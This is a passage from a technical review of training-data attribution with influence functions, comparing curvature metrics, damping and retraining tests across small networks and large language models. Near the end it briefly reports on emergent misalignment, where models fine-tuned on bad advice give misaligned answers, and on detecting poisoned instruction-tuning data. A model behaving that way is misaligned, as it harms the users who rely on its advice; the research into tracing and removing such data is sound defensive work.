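A second theorem assumes that the trained models follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which models with lower loss are more probable, and considers the limit where only the best models remain. Shifting each model by its influence function gives the closest match, measured by KL divergence, to the distribution without the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that this criterion doesn't depend on the coordinates. But it doesn't determine the flat component either. Their proof compares shifts to second order in $\epsilon$, and at that order adding movement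 in a flat direction changes neither the training loss nor the example's loss, so the match is equally good.

### A cloud of nearby weights

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, look at many weight settings around one trained model. They draw settings $w$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_i(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

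where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $w^*$ the trained weights. To do so, they take noisy gradient steps that the last term pulls back toward $w^*$. The influence of an example on a query is minus the covariance of their losses over these draws. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the example more weight should lower the query's loss.

Over a small cloud, the losses are nearly linear in the weights, so their covariance is about $g^\top\Sigma\,q$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. If the total loss is quadratic, $\Sigma$ is $(NH+\gamma I)^{-1}$, and this gives the damped influence score with the opposite sign, because it describes adding to a training example's weight instead of removing that weight.

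A wider cloud of sampled weights also picks up effects that gradients miss. Suppose a weight $w$ varies around zero with variance 1, and an example and a query both have loss $\tfrac12w^2$. Both gradients are zero at $w=0$, so the classical influence is zero. But the losses have a covariance of 0.5, which gives a Bayesian influence of −0.5. Upweighting the example would concentrate the samples near zero and lower the query's expected loss.

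The method never inverts a Hessian, but it still uses Euclidean distance to keep its draws near the trained weights. With $\gamma = 100$, this constraint alone lets each weight vary by about 0.1. In the network $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$, changing $c$ by 0.1 alters the output by 10% at $(a,c) = (1,1)$ and by 100% at $(10,0.1)$, which computes the same function. The loss also limits the draws, except in directions where the training outputs stay the same. In those directions, the Euclidean constraint alone determines the spread.

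Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma$ and a temperature setting are part of the definition of what they measure, and that there is no rigorous theory for choosing them. They found that accuracy in predicting retraining was stable across a wide range of settings. But changing $\gamma$ alone resizes the ball while still treating every weight equally, so it can't test the choice of a ball over other shapes. Kreer and colleagues also offer a normalized version, the correlation of the two losses, which stops highly variable examples from dominating but, like unit-length gradients, discards the size of the effect.

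### Outputs or training history?

In 2022, Bae and colleagues defended measuring the proximal response instead of the effect of retraining. They argued that many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't depend on exact retraining, and that retraining an unconverged model mostly shows the effect of training for longer. Their argument works for debugging a dataset but is weaker for historical claims, such as that a text taught the model a skill, because an example might have mattered early in training and left little trace in the finished model's gradients.

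For claims about the finished model, there is a good case for measuring everything in outputs, because people use a network's outputs, while the units of its weights are arbitrary implementation details. Replacing the Euclidean tie with a second output penalty over a broader set of inputs would change the matrix to $G+\lambda G_{\text{ref}}$. In the ReLU example, with the same input as the reference set and $\lambda = 1$, the score becomes 0.5 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$. Reference inputs are easy to state and criticize, whereas few people could say whether a damping of 0.01 is reasonable for a particular layer. Parameter directions that affect none of the reference outputs would still need some other rule.

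One reason to use the training geometry is that two networks with identical outputs can learn differently. With the same error on input 1, a small gradient descent step changes the output about 50 times as much at $(10,0.1)$ as at $(1,1)$. A metric built only from outputs gives both networks the same score, even though the next example would change one of them more. This difference matters to a claim that a training example caused a behavior, and we know which optimizer produced the model.

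But the records are often missing. Quirke and colleagues note that when an open-weight model is released with only a final checkpoint, researchers can unroll only the fine-tuning they run themselves.

For causal claims about training data, the training geometry is better justified because it follows from the event that the claim describes. This doesn't justify using gradient similarity in the stored weights, because that similarity results from heavy damping, which corresponds to a very short stretch of training under the rule $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$.

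## Does more accurate curvature give more accurate attribution?

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, so researchers can test it by changing the data and retraining the model. A more accurate curvature matrix fixes one source of error, but the prediction can still fail because the formula extrapolates from one point in a long training run, or because training is random and produces a different model each time.

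### Testing scores by retraining

*Leave-one-out retraining* removes one example, trains the model again and measures the change in the query's loss. Variation between random seeds can hide this effect, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues warned. Suppose removing an example changes the loss by 0.001, and changing the seed moves it with a standard deviation of 0.05. Estimating the example's effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would require training 20,000 models with the example and 20,000 without it.

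The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) gets a stronger signal by removing many examples at once. Researchers compute it in four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their results on the query.
3. Predict each subset's result by adding up the scores of the examples it leaves out.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results across subsets, then average over queries.

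In the example above, if the effects add up, the combined effect of the missing examples has a standard deviation of about 0.016 across random halves. Even exact estimates of every example's effect would get a correlation of only about 0.30 using one model per subset, compared with 0.91 using 50. The LDS therefore depends on both the attribution method and the number of seeds, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

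The LDS uses ranks, so it also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the LDS. *Better Hessians Matter* cites earlier work in which influence estimates ranked group removals well but could still have large absolute errors.

### Changing only the matrix

The cleanest test of the metric changes only the curvature matrix and keeps the models, gradients and retrainings fixed. *Better Hessians Matter* does this for small fully connected networks with tanh units. The researchers trained on 1,617 of the 1,797 images in the Digits dataset, which are handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels. They varied the length of training, the number of layers and the units per layer. For each setting they retrained 5,000 networks, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data.

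One study compared attributions computed with the exact Hessian, the full Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), the GGN's layer blocks, EKFAC and K-FAC. Attribution accuracy, measured by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), fell in that order, though the Hessian was only slightly ahead of the GGN in many cases. Approximation error rose in the same order. Adding layers lowered the LDS for every matrix and widened the gaps between their scores, while adding width changed little. The gaps narrowed as training approached convergence.

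The researchers measured matrix error by multiplying each training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian. A perfect inverse would return the original gradient. The table divides the change from the Hessian to K-FAC into four steps. Each cell gives a step's share of the added matrix error, followed by its share of the lost LDS, in percent.

| Network | Hessian to GGN | GGN to layer blocks | Blocks to EKFAC | EKFAC to K-FAC |
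|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, width 16, 10 epochs | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8 layers, width 16, 100 epochs | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8 layers, width 16, 1,000 epochs | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4 layers, width 16, 100 epochs | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1 layer, width 16, 100 epochs | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 1 layer, width 32, 100 epochs | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
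| 1 layer, width 64, 100 epochs | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1 layer, width 128, 100 epochs | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data. The original prints the LDS shares for the three wider networks with the opposite sign, but its text reports the same ordering of methods, so this table treats them as losses.)

An approximation step's share of the matrix error is a poor guide to its share of the loss in attribution accuracy. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN added 4% of the error but accounted for 72% of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs, going from layer blocks to EKFAC added 51% of the error but accounted for 9% of the LDS loss.

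Each percentage is a share of a loss, so it doesn't show how large the loss is. The paper's text describes the 72 as a drop in percentage points, but the four LDS figures in each row sum to 100, apart from rounding, so they must be shares. Where the methods score almost equally, a large share can represent a tiny difference in score. The estimates are also noisy for briefly trained and deep networks, which may explain why EKFAC appears to slightly outperform the exact blocks after 10 epochs.

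Further measurements help explain the pattern. The part of the Hessian that the GGN omits was large early in training and then shrank. Links between layers grew much stronger with depth, so discarding them did more harm in deep networks. K-FAC's eigenvectors, which EKFAC shares, also matched those of the true blocks less well as depth increased.

The experiment supports the claim that more accurate curvature gives more accurate attribution, at least for small networks on one dataset. Its main technical weakness is how the researchers inverted the matrices. They discarded every eigenvalue with an absolute value below 0.0001 and didn't test other cutoffs. The same cutoff can remove different directions from different matrices, so it could account for some of the gaps.

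### A small matrix error can reverse a ranking

A two-weight example shows how a smaller curvature error can do more damage to attribution. Suppose the true curvature is the identity, the query has gradient $(1, 1)$, and training examples A and B have gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(9, 3)$. The true scores are 11 for A and 12 for B.

An estimate of $\mathrm{diag}(2, 2)$ halves both scores. Its error, by the measure above, is 25% for each gradient, but B still ranks first. An estimate of $\mathrm{diag}(1, 5)$ has an error of only 0.6% for A and 6.4% for B, because it is wrong only for the second weight, where both gradients are small. But the scores become 10.2 for A and 9.6 for B, so A now ranks first.

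The error measure also depends on a choice of metric, because it uses the Euclidean length of a gradient. If we use one-tenth of the second weight as the parameter instead, the second entry of each gradient grows by a factor of 10. The errors for $\mathrm{diag}(1, 5)$ become 32% and 59%, while those for $\mathrm{diag}(2, 2)$ stay at 25%. Both estimates, converted to the new units, give the same influence scores as before. So which matrix is closer to the Hessian can depend on the parameterization, which is a good reason to test attribution by retraining instead.

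### Solving the same system more accurately

Wang and colleagues changed the curvature in larger networks with a method they call ASTRA. It starts with the EKFAC answer and repeatedly corrects it toward the answer that the full damped GGN would give. Let $G$ be the GGN, $\lambda$ the damping, $P$ the EKFAC matrix, $q$ the query gradient and $x_k$ the current answer. Each step computes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)\,x_k - q\big],$$

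where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\tilde\lambda$ is the damping for EKFAC. The bracket is zero only when $x_k$ solves the full system, so the final answer includes the links between layers that EKFAC discards. EKFAC affects how quickly the method converges but not the answer it converges to.

Suppose a model has a single weight, its damped curvature is 0.5, EKFAC estimates that curvature as 1, and the query gradient is 1. The correct answer is $1/0.5 = 2$, but EKFAC gives 1. With a step size of 1, ASTRA's next answers are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875.

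Wang and colleagues used the same damping for EKFAC and ASTRA in each setting, so comparing them on a single model isolates the effect of the curvature's accuracy. They tested fully connected networks on tables of numbers and small images, the convolutional network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the language model GPT-2, for which they fine-tuned 1,000 models to get the ground truth. ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting, reaching about 0.5 in many of them and often 0.6 when the researchers averaged scores from several trained models.

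The gain was especially large for ResNet-9, from 0.25 with EKFAC to 0.6 with averaged ASTRA scores, though some of that increase could come from the averaging. A convolution applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so EKFAC needs extra assumptions, such as that the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated.

These results also cast doubt on some earlier comparisons in which influence functions did worse than plain gradient similarity. Those comparisons used the standard iterative solver, which converges slowly and is very sensitive to its step size. If the solver hadn't converged, its bad scores are weak evidence about the metric it was supposed to use.

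### Damping and directions of low curvature

Stopping the standard solver early, after $J$ steps, adds damping of roughly $1/(\alpha J)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, that is 0.1. Wang and colleagues set the explicit damping to 0.0001 in one experiment, so stopping there would make the effective damping about 1,000 times the value they set.

That experiment tested whether low-curvature directions matter, using networks trained on MNIST digits and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Wang and colleagues kept only the directions with EKFAC eigenvalues above a threshold, which they lowered in tenfold steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. The LDS also kept rising after the solver had converged in those directions, while its solution was still improving in the flatter ones.

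So heavy damping and methods that keep only the sharpest directions can both discard useful information. But the training data constrain the weights least in flat directions, and the choice of metric matters most there. A method that ignores these directions still makes that choice.

There is less direct evidence on how much damping to use. *Better Hessians Matter* used no damping and left a sweep of values from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-1}$ for future work. In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues took their damping from SOURCE, the approximate unrolling method, which derives it from the training run.

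*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribution library for large language models. Its EKFAC tests set the damping in each layer to 0.1 times the layer's average eigenvalue. This damping adjusts automatically if someone multiplies all the layer's weights by a constant, but it can still be large compared with the curvature in most directions. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 99 are each 0.01, the average is about 1 and the damping is about 0.1, ten times the curvature in 99 of the 100 directions. The correction in each of those directions is then about 9, compared with 100 without damping.

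### When the Fisher matrix can replace the Hessian

The Digits experiment found that the cost of replacing the Hessian with the GGN depended on how long the network had trained. Lev and Wilson (2026), in *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix*, compare the accuracy of the two kinds of estimator mathematically. An earlier version, *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024), bounds the error in the predicted weights after removing example $i$. Using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian adds this term to the bound:

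$$\frac{2\,\tilde g_i\,\tilde C_f\,\bar E_n}{n\,\mu^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\tilde g_i$ is the length of the removed example's gradient, and $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature. The constant $\tilde C_f$ bounds how fast the gradients of the outputs change with the weights, and $\bar E_n$ sums the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs over the training examples. Like the residual part of the Hessian, the term is zero if the outputs are linear in the weights or the model fits every training example perfectly.

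This agrees with the Digits results, where the GGN step accounted for 72% of the lost LDS after 10 epochs and 5% after 1,000. But the proof requires the loss to curve upward by a minimum amount everywhere, which isn't true of neural networks, so it can't guarantee the same behavior for them.

Lev and Wilson also compared the two matrices on neural networks. For CIFAR-10 images of planes and cars, the same training images were influential under both matrices, and the scores differed by less than 20% of the largest score. The choice of matrix therefore mattered little for those images. The comparison didn't involve retraining, so it doesn't show whether either set of scores was accurate.

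Another test compared predictions of held-out loss for a network with 30,000 hidden units and almost no weight decay. The Fisher estimates followed the true trend, while the Hessian estimates were unusable. The Hessian did best in the Digits study, but it was computed differently there. The Digits networks were small enough that the Hessian could be decomposed exactly and its smallest eigenvalues discarded.

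Iterative solvers can fail on a Hessian because it may have negative curvature. At each step, the standard solver multiplies part of its answer by 1 minus the step size times the curvature. With a step size of 1 and a curvature of −0.1, that part grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, or about 14,000 over 100 steps. The Fisher matrix has no negative curvature, so a small enough step size prevents this growth.

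### Errors from approximating a training run

Even an exact curvature matrix at the final weights contains no information about the order of the data or the learning rates used during training. Quirke and colleagues compared methods that use different amounts of this information. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed the LDS over 50 queries and 400 retrained models.

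| Method | LDS | How it represents training |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | Differentiates every step |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | Approximates the run in a few segments |
| EKFAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | Uses only the final model |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | Uses only the final model, with compressed gradients |

Some of these gaps are far larger than the uncertainty in the scores, but none isolates the effect of the metric. MAGIC makes predictions for one specific training run. Quirke and colleagues' trainer can reproduce such a run exactly and remove a text by setting its weight in the loss to zero. MAGIC's lead over EKFAC therefore reflects its information about the run and the seed as well as the curvature.

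The gap between EKFAC and TrackStar could reflect even more differences in method. Besides using a different curvature matrix, TrackStar compresses each module's gradient to 1,024 numbers and scales the gradients to unit length. Quirke and colleagues attribute TrackStar's low score to the compression, but the scaling could also contribute, because the LDS adds up the scores of many examples.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, come closer to isolating the optimizer's metric. To get their ground truth, *trajectory-specific leave-one-out*, they remove one example from one training step, replay the rest of the run with the same batches, and record the change in the query's loss. Because the seed doesn't change, this measures the example's effect in that run rather than its average effect over many runs.

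They trained models with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, and attributed each run with two unrolling formulas. One assumed SGD, and the other followed AdamW's actual updates. These are some of the rank correlations with the ground truth:

| Model and learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST, 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST, 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
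| GPT-2, WikiText, 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText, 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca, 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca, 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better in all twelve tested combinations of model and learning rate. This is good evidence for using the training optimizer's metric to explain a training run, although the formula also includes momentum and weight decay, which aren't part of the metric.

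The small network also has errors that the metric can't fix. At the higher learning rate, the AdamW formula reached only 0.205. Both formulas estimate the effect of slightly reweighting an example, but removing an example is a finite change, and the mismatch grows with larger steps and longer runs. Deng and colleagues found almost perfect rankings for examples removed near the end of training, when few steps remained.

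They attribute most of the remaining error to this straight-line approximation. Some of it may still come from inaccurate curvature estimates, because the SGD formula they started from replaces each batch's Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, which they call a GGN.

### The same test on larger language models

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of ground truth for GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B. They trained each model on 512 short texts for 16 AdamW steps. They then replayed the run 50 times, leaving out a different text each time, and measured the loss on 64 other texts. Each training text appeared only once, so removing it from its batch removed it from the whole run.

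| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW formula, all weights | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW formula, 8,192 weights per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW formula, 512 weights per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EKFAC, full | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EKFAC, compressed | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

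(A dash means that the method exceeded the memory or disk limit. The two partial AdamW rows average the scores from ten random selections of weights.)

These numbers can't be compared with the 400-retraining results because they aren't LDS values. EKFAC's higher score on GPT-2 here, for example, doesn't mean the method improved. This test used a much shorter training run, kept the seed fixed, and removed one text instead of many.

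Full EKFAC didn't consistently beat the compressed version. It did worse on GPT-2, slightly better on Qwen and clearly better on OLMo. The GPT-2 gap is small, since the EKFAC implementation in Quirke and colleagues' library scored between the two on the same test (0.681). Compression changes the gradients and the damping as well as the curvature, so none of these differences can be attributed to the metric alone.

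The AdamW formula did better than full EKFAC on all three models, even when it used only 8,192 weights per layer. This isn't surprising for a run of 16 steps, because EKFAC predicts the response of a model held near its present outputs and weights, while the test measured what happened over a few small optimizer steps. EKFAC's damping was also unrelated to the length of the run or to AdamW's metric. A better approximation of the GGN would not fix that mismatch.

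MAGIC's score of 0.833 on GPT-2 roughly indicates how much error remains without any curvature approximation. MAGIC differentiates the run exactly, so its error must come mainly from treating a removal as a tiny reweighting, or from numerical noise. Adam makes the reweighting problem worse early in training. Its first step moves each weight by nearly the same amount whatever the size of the gradient, so only the gradient's sign matters. Suppose one text contributes 0.3 to a weight's gradient and the others contribute −0.2. Reweighting the text slightly leaves the sign positive, so the predicted effect on the step is close to zero, but removing the text reverses the step.

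Other methods try to reduce this kind of error without following the whole training run. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds some higher-order information about how the weights change when an example is removed, but users can still add up the scores of individual examples to get a score for a group. It reports accurate attribution in models with more parameters than data, where ordinary influence functions are less accurate.

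Bayesian influence functions replace the curvature matrix with random draws of nearby weights. In retraining tests by Kreer and colleagues, the method matched or exceeded EKFAC's LDS. It was about 100 times faster to evaluate on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, though EKFAC becomes more competitive when many queries share the same setup. These results support the method as a whole, but they can't show that the sampled covariance is a better metric, because the draws also capture nonlinear responses that a gradient formula misses.

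### Errors from randomness in training

Averaging the scores from several trained models reduces the error that comes from the seed. Wang and colleagues found that this helped ASTRA more than EKFAC. On FashionMNIST, the advantage of accurate curvature became much clearer after averaging. They suggest that either seed variation or inaccurate curvature can be the main limit on attribution accuracy. If the scores vary greatly between seeds, fixing the curvature may barely change the LDS without averaging over seeds as well.

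If a study finds no benefit from better curvature on a single model, the metric may have a real limit, or seed noise may have hidden the benefit. Testing both matrices with and without averaging would help separate these explanations.

In *F-INE*, Panda and colleagues (2026) build randomness into the definition of influence by treating it as a hypothesis test. An example has influence to the extent that its presence in the training data makes a detectable difference against the variation between runs. Their method estimates this from a single training run, and they used it to find poisoned examples in the instruction-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B.

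Whether seed variation counts as error depends on the claim. A fixed-seed test is appropriate for investigating why a released model gives a dangerous answer, because the question is about the run that produced that model. Deciding whether to remove a dataset from future training requires knowing its average effect over seeds, which MAGIC's near-perfect prediction of one run doesn't provide.

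## Do findings about what language models learned from their data depend on the metric?

Retraining tests check whether influence scores predict a change in a model's loss. Researchers studying large language models mostly use the scores instead to rank training texts for a query, then read the top texts and describe the kind of text the model learned from. A different metric would probably put different texts at the top, but the description might still hold.

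### Three findings and the metrics behind them

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues estimated influence with damped EKFAC on the MLP layers, the blocks that process each token position separately. For smaller models, the most influential training texts tended to share short strings of words with the query. For larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters, they more often shared its theme, and their influence held up better when they were in another language.

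*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) also used EKFAC, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It argues that reasoning draws on documents that demonstrate a procedure. Its results for facts were more mixed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) reports that, in those results, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

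*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) used TrackStar and found that influential text often doesn't state the fact in question. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, was better than TrackStar at finding text that does.

The trend toward abstraction and the claim about procedures both come from EKFAC, so neither shows that the other holds under a different metric. The difficulty with facts appeared under both EKFAC and TrackStar, which is better evidence that it doesn't depend on the metric, although the models, data and measures of success also differed.

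A small example shows how the metric could change a description. Suppose one direction in weight space reflects exact wording and has curvature 100, and another reflects theme and has curvature 1. The query has gradient $(10, 1)$. Text A shares the query's wording and has gradient $(10, 0)$, while text B shares the query's theme and has gradient $(0, 5)$.

| Score | A (same wording) | B (same theme) |
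|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 100 | 5 |
| Inverse curvature | 1 | 5 |
| Inverse curvature, damping of 1 | 0.99 | 2.5 |
| Inverse curvature, damping of 10 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

One researcher would conclude that the model learned from texts with overlapping words, and another that it learned from texts on the same theme. Changing only the damping can change which conclusion a researcher reaches. If the damping were smaller relative to the curvature in larger models, influence could appear to become more abstract with scale even if nothing else changed. The example shows why a result from one metric and one damping rule can't rule out this effect in Grosse and colleagues' models, though it doesn't show that the effect occurred there.

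### Corpora with a property removed

Sindlinger and colleagues built a test in which they knew which sentences could have taught a property directly:

1. Choose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and separate the sentences that have it from the rest of the corpus.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another, from the same initial weights, without those sentences.
3. Keep the test items that only the model with the whole corpus gets right.
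4. For each item, count how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences have the property.

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with up to 356 million parameters from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammatical test items were pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". To rank training sentences, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one, which mostly cancels the effect of the words both versions share.

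They compared gradient similarity, K-FAC and a version of TrackStar without the optimizer's statistics. All three methods compressed the gradients and scaled them to unit length, so the curvature matrix was nearly the only difference between them. The table shows the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the percentage of top-ten sentences that had the property.

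| Phenomenon | Accuracy with and without the sentences (%) | Items kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars") | 98.1 / 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore") | 86.0 / 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?") | 58.7 / 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
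| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself") | 75.0 / 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four phenomena. Gradient similarity and TrackStar both averaged about 40% across the four, and TrackStar did much worse than gradient similarity on wh-islands, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe gradient similarity as consistently the weakest method.

The description of what the model learned also changes with the metric in the wh-island row. Under K-FAC, about half of the top sentences contain the construction, so one could reasonably say that the model learned it from direct examples. Under TrackStar, fewer than one in six do.

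TrackStar's curvature matrix may explain its poor result. It combines the second moments of the training gradients and the query gradients to weaken directions that dominate the queries. If hundreds of queries test the same construction, the matrix might weaken the directions that encode the construction itself. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't vary this setting, so this explanation is a guess.

Differences of a few points mean little here. When the researchers judged the models' answers by a length-adjusted probability, only 8 negative-polarity items remained. K-FAC's result fell from 50.9% to 27.5% for those items and rose from 30.3% to 46.2% for reflexives, but the order of the three methods stayed the same.

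Variation between runs may also account for a good part of the 354 items in the table, which would make every metric look worse. The paired models saw their data in different orders, and only the model trained *without* the reflexive sentences got 103 of the reflexive items right.

### A keyword search can pass the same test

BM25 found reflexive sentences with 100% precision. It matched K-FAC on wh-islands but did worse than the best influence method on the other two phenomena.

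BM25 gets a perfect score because it relies on almost the same words that the researchers matched to identify reflexive sentences, such as "himself". Subtracting its score for the wrong sentence from its score for the right one removes the contribution of nearly every other word. BM25 uses no information about the model, so its results can't show whether the model learned anything from the sentences it finds.

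A method with a low score can still find relevant sentences. Most of K-FAC's other top sentences were linguistically related to the query. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because "his" also has to agree with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment in which Dai and colleagues (2026) removed influential sentences that their grammatical filters hadn't matched. This reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so at least some of this indirect evidence affects what models learn.

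The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample for wh-islands, the filter found 62% of the true cases, and 62% of the sentences it selected were correct. The percentages in the table therefore reflect errors in both attribution and labeling. They are better evidence of which metric finds recognizable examples than of which metric measures influence correctly.

### Facts without sentences that state them

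For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and only those whose two entities occur together in at least ten training sentences. They trained an additional model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, K-FAC was close behind, and gradient similarity was worst.

Under all three metrics, at most 35% of the top-ten sentences contained both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, for the model trained on the general corpus, and at most 26% did for the Wikipedia model. Most of the top sentences therefore didn't say how the two entities are related. BM25 did worse than the best influence method here because subtracting the score for a wrong answer left it searching mainly for the name of the right one.

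Only 19% of K-FAC's top sentences for the Wikipedia model contained both entities, while 66% contained just one. Some others expressed the right relation about a different entity, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" with neither entity. Sentences that mention one entity are much more common than sentences that mention both, so part of this pattern is unsurprising.

Another 22%, overlapping with these groups, had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to unit-length scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. The explanation fits how scaling works, but all three methods used it, so comparing them can't show how many of these fragments would disappear without it.

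Retraining gives evidence about facts without requiring a metric. The Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts. The researchers removed the sentences that contained both entities of a learned fact, along with separate mentions of the rarer entities. The model trained on the remaining text still learned 398 of the 659, or about 60%.

Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, and the filter probably missed some names. Another 158 facts were answered correctly only after the filtering, partly because it removed competing answers. Still, the result supports Chang and colleagues' finding that the text that contributes to a correct answer often doesn't state the fact.

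### The same matrix can give different rankings

Grosse and colleagues used EKFAC, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC in their main experiments. A supplementary test on 500,000 sentences per phenomenon suggests that this difference matters little. Average precision over the four grammatical phenomena was 56.1% with EKFAC and 55.9% with K-FAC, or 55.4% and 55.0% with a tenth of the damping. The two methods' rankings had correlations of at least 0.97.

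How researchers apply the matrix had a much larger effect. Sindlinger and colleagues usually compress each training gradient once and reuse it for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead kept the training gradients at full size and approximated each query gradient with a low-rank matrix, which stores far fewer numbers. In a test with 16 query pairs per phenomenon, rankings from this approach correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75.

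Yet the precision of the low-rank approach was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best alternative. Two procedures can therefore disagree about which sentences matter most while finding similar proportions of relevant ones. This supports broad descriptions of influential text, but not treating the exact order of the top five examples as a finding.

The choice of which weights to include in an influence score can also change a ranking. Leaving a layer out is equivalent to using a metric that assigns infinite length to any change in that layer's weights. Grosse and colleagues included only MLP layers, while Sindlinger and colleagues included all linear layers except the one that produces the output scores.

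Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with only one seed each, so their results are weak evidence about whether the same metric would do best on a model with billions of parameters.

### Fine-tuning

The gap between metrics looks smaller in fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), by Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, found that the identity matrix and EKFAC often performed equally well. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Quirke and colleagues add that removing the examples with high influence scores reduced this behavior as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text.

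Sindlinger and colleagues cite a workshop version of the paper, and *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists a withdrawn conference submission with the same title. Four of the paper's researchers have since published a more detailed study. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, and they computed gradients only for those matrices.

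Paulo and colleagues then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 combinations of initialization and data order per condition. On the career advice dataset, the original model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Across the three datasets, EKFAC separated the examples only slightly better than the cosine similarity of uncorrected gradients.

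With either metric, the experiment supports the claim that some bad advice does more damage than other bad advice, but it doesn't show that the two metrics identify the same examples. Suppose two scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with an example's true effect, their errors are independent, and the effects and errors are normally distributed. Removing the top fifth of examples by either score then has the same expected effect. But the scores have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, and their top fifths share about 31% of their examples, compared with 20% by chance.

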